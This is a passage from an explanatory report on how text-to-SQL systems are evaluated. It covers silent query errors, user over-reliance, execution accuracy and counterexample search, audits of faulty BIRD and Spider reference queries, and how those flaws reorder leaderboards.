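A database normally rejects only the first kind of error, so it would let through about nine in ten of the errors. The most common mismatch with the question was selecting the wrong columns or calculation for the result. In ratios, the models often used the wrong numerator or denominator.

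A better model did not reduce every type of error. When one of the systems, MAC-SQL, switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, its errors of the first kind on BIRD fell from 96 to 17, and its mismatches with the question fell from 304 to 156. But incorrect comparisons of a value with a list rose from 15 to 22. In one example, a game card belonged to two sets, and the query compared the set code with both using `=` instead of `IN`. SQLite, the database in the test, used only the first set and gave no error message.

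The NL2SQL-BUGs benchmark focuses entirely on silent errors. It has 999 wrong queries and 1,019 right ones, which three older systems wrote for BIRD questions. Two doctoral students sorted the errors into 9 categories and 31 subtypes. Wrong columns and wrong tables were the most common, followed by faulty conditions and values.

The benchmark also shows how hard these errors are to recognise. Six models from 2024 judged whether each query was correct, and they were right 75% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. They were especially poor at naming errors with `DISTINCT`, which the best of them identified in only 7% of the queries that contained such errors.

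The exact shares depend on how researchers define the error categories and on who or what sorts the errors. Tian and Zhang used GPT-4o to classify failures in their more recent breakdown of BIRD, and it was right in 88 of 100 manually checked cases.

### What user studies have found

People can sometimes tell that a query is wrong even though it runs, because it returns nothing or an absurd number. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) looked at the errors that remained after people had a chance to check. They recruited 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL and gave each 12 BIRD questions. Half used a commercial tool built on GPT-4o, which showed its SQL and let them edit it. The other half wrote their own queries.

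The tool cut the time per question by 31%, but its users got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote SQL by hand. The sample was too small to confirm that gap, part of which came from one session in which the tool kept timing out.

Of the tool group's 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran and returned a plausible result, and five were empty. The group writing SQL by hand had 43 wrong answers, of which 26 looked plausible. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten tool users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also matched the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

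Ipeirotis and Zheng acknowledge that these figures don't measure how often people catch a wrong query. The study kept each participant's final query but not the model's first attempt, so it has no record of errors that people noticed and fixed. To measure how often people catch errors, they propose planting known errors in the generated queries and counting how many people find them.

The participants' comments were not a reliable sign of accuracy either. The four tool users with usable recordings said something positive on 23 tasks, and 10 of those tasks ended in a wrong answer. The questions came with hints about which columns to use, so ordinary questions without hints could be harder to check.

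Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier experiment by Ning and colleagues, which tested ways to help people find and repair errors in SQL that a model had written. Some participants had a step-by-step explanation, a diagram or a dialogue to help them, but none of these significantly improved accuracy or speed over editing the query directly. The dialogue often introduced new errors.

Another design, SQLucid, did better. It explains a query in ordinary language, highlights the matching parts and lets the user edit them. In a 30-person study, participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% and 56% for two earlier tools. SQLucid also narrowed the gap between novices and experts. Still, people asked to repair a query have a reason to look for mistakes, and someone who receives a plausible sales figure may not.

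An experiment on general questions gives some idea of what happens without that prompt. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with an answer from a fictional AI system. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both. This is how often people agreed with the wrong ones:

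| What came with the wrong answer | People who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% |

The overall level of agreement is probably unusually high, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test. The wrong answers therefore often seemed more plausible than the right ones. The differences between the rows are more useful. People were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with an explanation, and less likely when it came with sources.

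An explanation also discouraged further questions. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, 28% of people said they would probably ask a follow-up, compared with 65% when it had no explanation or sources. If people treat database answers the same way, a fluent explanation of the calculation could make them less likely to question a wrong total.

Some explanations contradicted the answer, and people relied less on those. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could spot that error without knowing either figure beforehand.

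### What makes an error noticeable

A large error is easier to notice, but only if the reader knows roughly what to expect. Suppose the shop usually takes between 120 and 180 a month. The owner would find it strange if a fan-out error turned February's total from 150 into 270, but not if including the test order turned 140 into 150. A new employee might accept both wrong totals.

This kind of check doesn't always require knowing SQL. The shop's owner may have a better sense of its normal revenue than a database specialist. But people often ask because they don't know what the answer should be, and their expectations can be wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones when neither came with an explanation or sources.

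Someone who can read the query can check the calculation without knowing the expected result. This is the check non-specialists most clearly lack, and Ipeirotis and Zheng did not test anyone without SQL skills. Even an expert may overlook a missing default filter, such as the one that excludes the shop's test orders.

A second source can reveal an error that the query doesn't show, as long as the source is independent. The owner could compare the month's total with the payment provider's records, allowing for refunds and differences in dates, but a dashboard that uses the same faulty join will repeat the wrong total. People also have to look at the source, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time when links were available.

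Readers can also check a number by looking at the rows behind it, often without knowing SQL. One of Sarı's questions was which state Mercer University is in. Two models searched for any name containing "Mercer" and also returned Mercer County Community College in New Jersey, which a reader could see in the result. The query for authors named Adam made the same kind of mistake but returned only a count. A list of the 39 names would have shown Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams.

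## What execution accuracy measures and what it misses

Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries whose result matches the reference query's result on a test database. For N questions, let Rᵢ be the result of the reference query for question i and R̂ᵢ the result of the generated query:

EX = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1(R̂ᵢ = Rᵢ)

The function 1(·) equals 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. The score covers only the query's result, so it doesn't detect mistakes in the written answer.

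### Why results replaced query text

An older metric, exact match, compares the queries themselves. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* is a survey of the field, and *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out that two queries fail this test if they differ only in the order of their conditions. For example, these two lines select the same orders:

```sql
WHERE placed_at >= '2026-02-01' AND placed_at < '2026-03-01'
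WHERE placed_at < '2026-03-01' AND placed_at >= '2026-02-01'
```

The Spider benchmark relaxed the rule by comparing each clause of a query separately. But Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, note that a filter written differently could still fail.

Comparing results doesn't penalize a query for how it reaches its answer, but the score then depends on which rows the test database contains.

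### Matches by coincidence

Three different queries return 4 on the shop's table, but a single new order separates them:

| Query on 10 March | Original six orders | With another order by Ana on 6 February |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in calendar February | 4 | 5 |
| Different customers in February | 4 | 4 |
| Orders in the past 30 days | 4 | 4 |

If the reference query counts February's orders, all three queries pass on the original table. Both wrong queries fail once the new order is added. One counts customers, so it counts Ana only once even though she now has two orders in February. The other uses a 30-day window, which starts after the new order's date of 6 February.

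A wrong query is more likely to match a small whole number by chance than a longer result. If the question had also asked for the value of the orders, the 30-day query would have returned 110 instead of 150 and failed on the same data. Empty results are a particular problem. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that many different wrong queries can return nothing when the test data is sparse. If the shop sold no umbrellas in February, a query that misspelled "umbrella" would also return 0 and pass.

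One of BIRD's reference queries gives the right answer only by coincidence. The question is how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia, and the query uses `COUNT(city)`, which counts rows. Each city in Orange County has one row, so the count is correct. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same query returns 36 for Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but only 16 cities. A query with `COUNT(DISTINCT city)` is right for both counties.

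Alrashed and colleagues argue that a reference query isn't good enough just because it answers the question it was written for. By that standard, `SELECT 16` would be a correct way to count Loudoun County's cities, even though it ignores the data and always returns 16.

### Agreement on every database

A stricter test would require two queries to agree on more than one database. Renggli and colleagues give the standard definition of equivalence, which is that no valid database makes the two queries return different results:

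Q₁ ≡ Q₂ means that Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every valid database D

A valid database is one that obeys the rules of the schema, such as having only one row in `orders` for each order number.

No program can decide, for every pair of SQL queries, whether the two are equivalent. A program could run both queries on larger and larger databases, and if they differ, it would eventually find a database on which they return different results. But if they are equivalent, the search would never stop, because matching results on every database tried so far don't rule out a difference on the next one.

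No program can determine, for every pair of SQL queries, whether the two are equivalent. SQL can express any statement of first-order logic about a set of tables, so for any such statement, someone can write a query that returns a row exactly when that statement is true. If no database makes the statement true, the query is equivalent to one that never returns anything. Otherwise, it isn't. A program that could always check equivalence could therefore determine whether any given statement is true in some database, which the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved impossible in 1950.

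Tools can still check many pairs of queries for equivalence. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) divides these tools into provers, which can show that two queries are equivalent but accept only limited kinds of SQL, and bounded refuters, which accept more SQL and search for a small database on which the queries give different results. Finding one proves that the queries are not equivalent, but if the refuter finds none, they could still differ on a larger database.

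### How SpotIt finds a counterexample

A counterexample database is one on which two queries return different results. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, built a tool that looks for one whenever a generated query has already matched the reference on the test database. It works in five steps:

1. SpotIt starts with at most one row in each table and fills the rows with unknowns, such as x, instead of values.
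2. It writes a formula for what each query would return, given those unknowns and the rules of the schema.
3. It adds the condition that the two results differ.
4. A solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they form a counterexample database. If none exist, SpotIt allows one more row per table and tries again, up to five.
5. SpotIt runs both queries on the counterexample in a real database to confirm that the results differ.

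Suppose one query selects rows where `id > 1` and the other selects rows where `id > 2`. With a single row whose `id` is x, the results differ if:

(x > 1 and x ≤ 2) or (x > 2 and x ≤ 1)

The only whole number that works is 2, so the counterexample is a table with one row and an `id` of 2.

A database needs at least two rows to distinguish a query that counts February's orders from one that counts the customers who placed them. With one row, both queries return 1 if the order is from February and 0 if it isn't. With two rows, the solver can assign two February orders to the same customer, so the first query returns 2 and the second returns 1. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the row limit from one to seven, SpotIt found many more counterexamples with two rows than with one, but raising the limit beyond three added few more.

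If SpotIt finds nothing, the guarantee covers only databases up to the limit. For a limit of K rows per table:

Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every valid database D with at most K rows in each table

### How much measured accuracy falls

Klopfenstein and colleagues tested ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. They checked whether generated queries that matched the reference query's result on the test database had a counterexample, meaning another database on which the two queries return different results. They report that accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2% when queries with a counterexample were counted as wrong, although the figures in their results table give a fall of 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points. The system with the highest execution accuracy fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, and from first place to fourth, because 207 of its matching queries had a counterexample.

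Most of those 207 queries were probably not mistakes. A counterexample shows that two queries differ, but not which one is wrong. In a random sample of 50 of the system's queries with counterexamples, the main problem was the generated query in 26% of cases and an ambiguous question in 10%. In most of the others, the reference query was at fault. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the 207 queries were wrong and had passed by coincidence, which is 3.5% of all the questions.

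One ambiguous question asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and diagnosed with Behcet disease did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts examinations, while the generated query counts each patient once. Both return 2 on BIRD's database, but they would return different numbers if one of these patients had two examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both queries defensible, since the first measures the hospital's workload and the second measures the number of people.

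SpotIt can miss differences because its formulas don't cover all of SQL. It could handle 94% to 97% of the matching pairs from BIRD, but only 51% of GPT-5's matching queries on 135 harder questions from Spider 2.0. GPT-5's measured accuracy on those questions fell from 42.2% to 36.3%. Matching queries that SpotIt couldn't handle still counted as correct, so a complete check could have lowered the score further.

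Whether two queries' results match can also depend on the database product. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) describes two queries that differ only in the order of their joined tables. VeriEQL, the tool that SpotIt extends, reported a counterexample, meaning a database on which the two queries should give different results. Both queries returned −1 on that database in SQLite, but their results differed in MySQL when the rows were inserted in a particular order.

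This kind of search can also improve training. When Zhu and Choi trained their model, they used it to recheck each query whose result matched the reference, with up to two rows per table and a 30-second limit. They wanted to keep the model from learning from coincidental matches.

### Counterexamples that could never happen

A solver can return any values that make its formula true, even if no real database would contain them. For the shop, it might return an order placed in the year 1000. A difference that appears only on such data may not matter.

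In *SpotIt+*, Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) tried to make the counterexamples more realistic. Their example is a BIRD question about districts where the average income is more than 8,000 but no more than 9,000. The reference query wrongly includes 8,000, and the generated query excludes it. Both queries return the same result on the test database because the lowest income in it is 8,110. SpotIt found the difference using a district with an income of exactly 8,000, which is plausible, but it named the district "2147483648".

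SpotIt+ looks for five kinds of rule in the test database and requires counterexamples to obey them:

| Kind of rule | Example for the shop |
|---|---|
| Range | order values are between 10 and 60 |
| Fixed list of values | status is "completed" or "refunded" |
| No missing values | every order has a customer |
| One column determines another | the same postcode always has the same city |
| One number is never above another | a discount never exceeds the order's value |

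Some of these rules hold only by accident, so a language model selects which to keep and widens ranges that are too narrow. This left 1,916 of 6,264 rules for BIRD's 11 databases. In the income example, a strict range of 8,110 to 12,541 would have excluded 8,000, where the error appears, but the model widened the range.

In the same study, measured accuracy for the ten systems fell by 8.7 to 12.5 percentage points without these rules and by 6.1 to 8.8 points with them, so the rules removed between a quarter and a third of the counterexamples. But a bad rule can also hide a real error. If the shop allows guest orders but has not yet had one, a rule that every order has a customer would hide a filter that wrongly drops guest orders.

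### Useful answers that fail

Execution accuracy can also reject a good answer. *SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a BIRD question that asks for the names and full street addresses of certain schools. The reference query returns each school's name and street. Two systems used the correct filter but also returned the city and postcode, so both scored 0. Since the question asked for a full address, those extra columns arguably made the answers better.

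Benchmarks can relax the comparison, but Renggli and colleagues warn that each relaxation lets some wrong answers through. The shop's data and a few similar cases show the trade-off:

| Relaxation | Useful answer that now passes | Wrong answer that can also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore row order | the right orders, listed differently | a ranking that starts with the smallest order |
| Ignore repeated rows | a list of customers with Ana on it twice | a list of order values that a join has repeated |
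| Ignore column order | value before count instead of after it | home and away goals the wrong way round |
| Allow extra columns | schools with their postcodes | several possible totals side by side |
| Allow a 3% difference | 38.6 instead of 38.57 | 38.57 instead of 37.50, caused by fan-out |

BIRD compares results as sets, so it ignores row order and repeated rows. If someone asks for the value of each February order, the right list is 60, 50, 30 and 10. A query that joins `order_lines` might return 60, 60, 50, 30, 30, 30 and 10, which passes because it contains the same four values. Adding up that list gives 270 instead of 150.

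More careful rules avoid some of these mistakes. Alrashed and colleagues check row order only if the reference query sorts its rows, and always count repeated rows. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) ignores column names and allows extra columns, but requires the right number of rows. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* also accepts extra columns, because an experienced user can easily drop them. A wrong number of rows, however, may go unnoticed and always requires a new query.

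How strict a rule should be depends on how people will use the answer. Zeng and colleagues argue that in business software, rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw. That makes sense for an oddly named column, which a reader can see and ignore, but less sense for a flaw in a sales total, which the reader may have no way to see.

### Testing on several databases

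A test suite runs both queries on several databases and passes the generated query only if the results match on all of them. Zhu and colleagues list several such tools, including XData, which produces data that separates a query from slightly altered versions of it. For the shop's reference query, the altered versions and the rows that expose them might be:

| Altered query | Row that exposes it |
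|---|---|
| No end date | an order in March |
| Counts customers | a second February order by the same customer |
| Includes the end date | an order at exactly midnight on 1 March |

The shop's original table contains only the first of these rows. A suite can therefore expose errors in handling repeats, boundary dates and missing values, but only if at least one database contains rows that reveal them. Klopfenstein and colleagues warn that random data may never include such rows if the two queries differ only on a very specific combination of values. Even a large suite can't show that two queries agree on every database.

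In *ParSEval*, Chen, Miao and colleagues describe a tool that generates new databases for each pair of queries. When the two queries return different results, the tool shows the database where they differ, so a developer can judge whether the difference matters. It can also compare the results both with and without counting repeated rows, which would reveal the fan-out in the list of order values.

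### Partial credit for tables and totals

Execution accuracy gives the same score of 0 to a table with one missing row and a table with nothing right. Malekpour and colleagues propose two scores that count matching cells instead:

Execution precision = matching cells / cells in the generated result

Execution recall = matching cells / cells in the reference result

Low precision means the result contains things it shouldn't, and low recall means something is missing. In the schools example, one system returned both columns in the reference plus two others, so its precision was 50% and its recall was 100%.

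This works well for tables but not for a single number. Suppose the shop doesn't count test orders as sales, and a model forgets to exclude them from three February queries:

| Question | Right result | Model's result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which orders were sales? | 102, 103, 104 | 102, 103, 104, 105 | 75% | 100% |
| How much did each customer spend? | Ana 60, Ben 50, Cem 30 | the same, plus test account 10 | 75% | 100% |
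| What was the total? | 140 | 150 | 0% | 0% |

The model makes the same mistake each time, but only the scores for the first two results show that it included too much. The total is a single cell, which is wrong, so both of its scores are 0%. They would also be 0% if the model had returned 270 because of fan-out, or an unrelated number such as the number of umbrellas in stock.

An experiment by Malekpour and colleagues shows the same limitation. They put one error at a time into correct BIRD queries. Removing a column lowered recall by 43 percentage points and left precision unchanged. Removing a filter on groups lowered precision by 61 points and left recall unchanged. But swapping one aggregate function for another, such as `SUM` for `AVG`, reduced both scores to zero.

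Giving more credit to totals closer to the right one would not solve this, because the smallest errors, which are the hardest to notice, would score highest.

Lageweg and colleagues score the query as well as its result. The query's score depends on which measures and filters it uses, so a wrong total based on the right column scores differently from one based on the wrong column. This gives a developer a clue about where a number went wrong, which comparing results alone can't provide.

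Partial credit doesn't help detect coincidental matches, because identical results still get full marks. *BAPPA* (2025) uses a similar score, Soft-F1, that is less sensitive to column order and missing values. On the shop's original table, Soft-F1 would also give full marks to the query that counted customers instead of orders.

### Asking a model to judge

A language model can judge a generated query by comparing its text with the reference query. Unlike a comparison of results, this can catch a coincidental match. For example, the judge can identify `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` as a count of customers, even if it returns the same 4 as a count of orders. A judge that is also given the Behcet question can accept either interpretation of it. But it can't apply the shop's rule that test orders are excluded unless the reference query or a written definition includes that rule.

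Judges also make mistakes. Zeng and colleagues warn that a judge's verdict can change between runs or after a small change to the prompt, so their system runs the judge several times. One of the prompts they tried, Miniature and Mull, instructs the model to imagine a small database and look for a case where the queries return different results. This resembles SpotIt's search, but the model may work out the results incorrectly.

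*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) compared judges with execution accuracy on queries that call an AI model while they run, for example to classify the text in each row. These are the results on Google's BigQuery database:

| Method | Right queries accepted | Wrong queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 36% | 91% |
| Judge that explains and compares the queries | 76% | 91% |
| Judge that looks for a counterexample | 68% | 100% |
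| The same judge, also shown the results | 56% | 90% |

Execution accuracy is at a disadvantage here because an AI model can give different answers each time the same query runs. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary sales counts. The last two rows are more relevant to coincidental matches. Showing the judge the real results made it worse at recognising both right and wrong queries, because the results conflicted with the instruction to invent a counterexample.

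## Wrong reference answers and what they do to rankings

Execution accuracy treats the reference query as the right answer. If the reference is wrong, a system loses the point for answering the question correctly and gains it for repeating the annotator's mistake. Several research teams have checked how often references are wrong, and each found hundreds of faulty questions.

### An audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

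In January 2026, Jin and Zhu published an audit of 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from the benchmark's public development (Dev) set. They also audited the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries. The audit had three stages:

1. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model examined each question. It could run up to 30 rounds of test queries on the database before reporting any problems.
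2. Two of the researchers independently checked every question the agent had flagged. When they disagreed, the whole team of four discussed it.
3. The researchers looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty questions that a company called Arcwise had found earlier.

The agent flagged 274 BIRD questions, and the researchers agreed on 228. The third stage brought the total to 263, or 52.8%. For Spider 2.0-Snow, they agreed on 70 of 79 flagged questions and ended with 76, or 62.8%. They sorted the errors into four patterns, and a question could have more than one:

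| Pattern | Example | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | latitude and longitude in the wrong order | 77 | 37 |
| The query doesn't fit the data or schema | counting rows that a join has repeated | 152 | 44 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | treating "K-12" as grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | two columns could hold the diagnosis | 78 | 18 |

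The swapped coordinates were in a question about the weather near a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake expects the longitude first, so the reference query looked up a place in Ukraine.

These error rates count an ambiguous question as an error even if its reference query follows a reasonable reading, so they are not rates of wrong answers. The fourth pattern also includes unclear output formats. For example, the reference queries for seven Spider questions remove quotation marks from the text. The questions don't mention this, but answers that keep the marks fail. Excluding every question with the fourth pattern still leaves 185 faulty BIRD questions (37%) and 58 faulty Spider questions (48%).

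Both rates also describe older versions of the benchmarks. Jin and Zhu used Spider's reference queries as they stood on 20 August 2025, and the Spider team updated them on 29 October. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, another paper by the same team (Jin, Choi and colleagues), gives a different rate, 66.1%. In November 2025, BIRD (2025) released a Dev set with revised questions, notes and reference queries, after at least one earlier clean-up in September 2023.

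The audit may also have missed errors, because the researchers did not fully review questions that nobody had flagged. Their agent found 138 of Arcwise's 161 faulty questions (86%). But when Zhu and Choi used an o3-based reviewer on BIRD's training questions, it caught only 24.5% of the errors that experts eventually found.

### Re-scoring 16 systems

To see how much the errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from the 1,534 in BIRD's Dev set and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, the wording of 19 questions and the notes for 17. For six questions, they also added rows to the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass by coincidence. They ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both the original and corrected versions.

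Accuracy rose for 12 systems and fell for four. The largest fall was from 56% to 52%, a relative change of −7%, and the largest rise was from 62% to 81%, or +31%. Systems moved five places on average and as many as nine:

| System | Original rank | Rank after corrections | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1st | 7th | fell |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2nd | 11th | fell |
| GSR | 4th | 13th | +3% |
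| GenaSQL | 6th | joint 1st | +27% |
| CHESS | 7th | joint 1st | +31% |
| MAC-SQL | 14th | 5th | +29% |

CHESS gained partly because some of its correct answers had been marked wrong under the original reference queries. On 12 questions, correcting only the reference query changed the grade of its answer from wrong to right. In five of those, the original reference query lacked `DISTINCT` inside a count.

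The shop's data shows how this happens. Suppose a benchmark asks how many customers have placed an order, and its reference query counts names without `DISTINCT`. It returns 6, although the table has only four customers:

| System's query | Result | Faulty reference (6) | Corrected reference (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `COUNT(customer)` | 6 | passes | fails |
| `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` | 4 | fails | passes |

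To compare whole rankings, Jin and Zhu used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n systems without ties, where system i differs by dᵢ places between the rankings:

r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The ranking of systems on the original 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full uncorrected Dev set, which suggests that the sample ranks systems much as the full set does. The rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions had a correlation of only 0.32.

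Unclear questions contributed to the difference. When people corrected only the reference queries and left the questions and notes alone, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.59 with the fully corrected one. Leaving out the added database rows changed the ranking little, with a correlation of 0.95.

### How much 100 questions can show

A hundred questions is a small sample for ranking 16 systems. At an accuracy of 62%, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so systems a few points apart could easily swap places on another sample. The correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise because it is based on only 16 systems, and its plausible range is roughly −0.2 to 0.7.

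The corrections turned 26 of CHESS's answers from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong, which is very unlikely to be chance. For SFT CodeS-15B, the system whose accuracy fell most, 9 answers became right and 13 became wrong, a difference that could be chance. Results may also vary between runs of the same system. CHESS gained a net 22 answers on the corrected questions but only 19 overall, so it must have lost a net three on the unchanged ones.

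Zhu and Choi later ran GenaSQL and OpenSearch-SQL with GPT-5.2 on a corrected version of all 498 Mini-Dev questions. OpenSearch-SQL scored 88.2% and GenaSQL 84.9%, which reversed their order on the corrected sample, where GenaSQL had ranked far higher. The newer model may explain the reversal, but the result is a reason not to rely on any one system's rank. The evidence that corrections can reorder a leaderboard is stronger than the evidence for any particular new order.

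### Google's estimate

Alrashed and colleagues at Google found faulty references using a verifier that tests queries on small invented databases. They ran it on the reference queries of BIRD, the original Spider and a smaller benchmark called KaggleDBQA, and it rejected 1,067 of them.

The researchers divided these by benchmark and by whether the verifier had also rejected a model's query for the same question. This gave six groups, and they checked 15 references from each by hand. To estimate the total for a benchmark, they multiplied each group's size by the share of its sample that was faulty. For BIRD, the sum was:

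(14/15 × 172) + (7/15 × 404) ≈ 349

| Benchmark | References rejected | Faulty in the sample | Estimated faulty | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 576 | 21 of 30 | 349 | 202 to 467 |
| Spider | 434 | 22 of 30 | 290 | 184 to 364 |
| KaggleDBQA | 57 | 20 of 30 | 35 | 23 to 44 |
| All three | 1,067 | 63 of 90 | 674 | 359 to 910 |

The BIRD estimate is about 23% of the Dev set. It leaves out any faulty references that the verifier accepted, so the full number could be higher. As in Jin and Zhu's audit, the faulty cases include ambiguous questions.

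When the verifier rejected the reference but accepted the model's query, 43 of the 45 sampled references were faulty, compared with 20 of 45 when it rejected both. Benchmark maintainers looking for errors could therefore start with the cases where the verifier rejects only the reference.

Alrashed and colleagues write in their abstract that over two-thirds of "generator failures" come from flawed benchmark labels. Their sample does not support this, because it consisted of rejected reference queries, which only partly overlap with the questions a generator failed. In the question about cities in Orange County, for example, the faulty reference and the generated query returned the same number, so the benchmark recorded no failure. Even among rejected references, the estimated share with flawed labels is 674 of 1,067, or 63%, which is less than two-thirds. The researchers suggest a further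 experiment that samples generated queries marked right and wrong.

### Corrected versions of BIRD

Other teams have corrected larger parts of BIRD. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, had ten graduate students review the Dev set over 15 days, and they corrected 412 questions. Zhu and Choi had experts check about 2,500 questions from the training set and found errors in 61%. The estimates for BIRD vary widely:

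| Who checked | Questions | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alrashed and colleagues | Dev set, rejected references only | about 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | Dev set | 27% |
| Arcwise | 498 from Mini-Dev | 32% |
| Jin and Zhu | the same 498 | 53% |
| Zhu and Choi | about 2,500 from the training set | 61% |

The teams checked different questions and had different standards for what counts as an error, but how thoroughly they checked also affected how many errors they found. Jin and Zhu found 102 more faulty questions than Arcwise in the same 498.

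Corrections can also be wrong. In Zhu and Choi's project, 16.2% of the first-round corrections failed a second expert's check. Jin and Zhu revised their own rule for deciding which Formula 1 drivers finished a race. They first counted every driver who was laps behind the winner as a finisher, but later required a driver to have covered at least 90% of the winner's distance.

Another problem is that researchers who correct the reference answers used to test their own system may notice errors that hurt its score more readily than errors that help it. On the set they had corrected, Wang and colleagues' system beat the systems they compared it with by 8.47 percentage points. On the original Dev set, it was 5.15 points ahead of OpenSearch-SQL but slightly behind Chase-SQL.

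Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTNLQ*, examined one BIRD database of petrol station payments. BIRD's notes define total price as amount times price, but several reference queries used only one of the two. Correcting for this raised their system's accuracy on that database from 65.6% to 71.9%. But one of the system's queries that they present as correct has a fan-out error, because it adds a customer's January consumption once for every transaction the customer made.

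### Learning the annotators' mistakes

Wrong references do more damage when a model trains on them, because the training rewards it for repeating the mistakes. Zhu and Choi trained Kimi K2.6 on BIRD's original training set and tested it on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. The training lowered its accuracy by 7 points on one and 5 on the other. Training it with the same method on their much smaller corrected set raised accuracy by about 10 and 9 points.

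Some of that gain could come from learning the research group's own conventions, since members of the same group also helped correct the test questions. But the corrected data also helped another model, Qwen3-235B, on a different benchmark. Its accuracy on two versions of Spider 2.0 was 12 to 14 points higher after training on the corrected data than after training on the original data.

Developers can also build a benchmark's mistakes into a prompt. Wang and colleagues' prompt tells the model to calculate age by subtracting the birth year from the current year, which Jin and Zhu count as an error. It also tells the model not to check for missing values unless the user asks. These rules match BIRD's references, but they would produce the wrong age for some people and leave invalid records in a count. The step that includes them raised accuracy on the original Dev set by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

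### How to read a score

Faulty references limit how precisely a benchmark can measure a system's errors. Let m be the measured error rate, t the true error rate and q the share of questions with faulty references. If scoring is otherwise correct, only those questions can have the wrong verdict, so:

m − q ≤ t ≤ m + q

If a system scores 88% and 12% of the reference answers are faulty, its true error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. If only 5% of the reference answers are faulty, the range narrows to between 7% and 17%.

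The actual effect is usually smaller than these limits, because a faulty reference doesn't always change whether an answer is marked correct, and some changes cancel out. In Jin and Zhu's test, corrections turned an average of 16.4 answers per system from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. That is about half of the 48 corrected questions, for a net gain of 8.4 points. Some of that gain came from clearer questions rather than better references.

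Comparisons with people need the same care. Zhu and Choi's model scored as well on the corrected versions of Mini-Dev as people did on BIRD's hidden test set. The hidden set has different questions, and outside researchers cannot audit it, so the human score doesn't show how people would do on the corrected questions.

The remaining failures are more useful than the score for understanding silent errors. Zhu and Choi attributed 44 of the 64 failures they examined to ambiguous questions and 20 to the model. In 12 of those 20, the model left out a filter that the data required, such as one excluding rows that aren't schools. BIRD's annotators made the same kind of mistake, so a benchmark with uncorrected references could have marked some of these answers as correct.

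## Agreed metric definitions and tests against them

A semantic layer supplies the rules that a schema leaves out, such as the shop's rule that test orders don't count as sales. The organisation writes down how it calculates each metric once, and every query for that metric should then follow the definition.

### What a definition records

To define monthly sales, the shop has to make four decisions. The last column shows where dbt, a widely used tool for preparing company data, records each one, according to dbt Labs' *Semantic models* and dbt Labs' *Metric properties*:

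| Decision | The shop's choice | Field in dbt |
|---|---|---|
| Grain: what does one row stand for? | an order | primary entity |
| Population: which rows count? | all orders except those from the test account | `filter` |
| Date column: which date decides the month? | when the customer placed the order | `agg_time_dimension` |
| Formula: how do the rows become a number? | count them | `agg` and `expr` |

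Two metrics built on the same table can need different dates. dbt Labs' *Migrate to the latest YAML spec* gives an example of two counts of the same subscriptions, one by the date a subscription became active and the other by the date it was created. A subscription created in January and activated in February would fall in February in the first count and January in the second.

It can take several conditions to define which records a metric counts. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, gives the example of a group of car dealers whose "service revenue" covers only closed repair orders, retail customers, posted charges and active dealers. When Claude Opus 4.8 had only the schema, it wrote a query for last month's service revenue that ran but applied none of these conditions.

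In a simplified format, the shop's definition might be:

```yaml
name: monthly_sales
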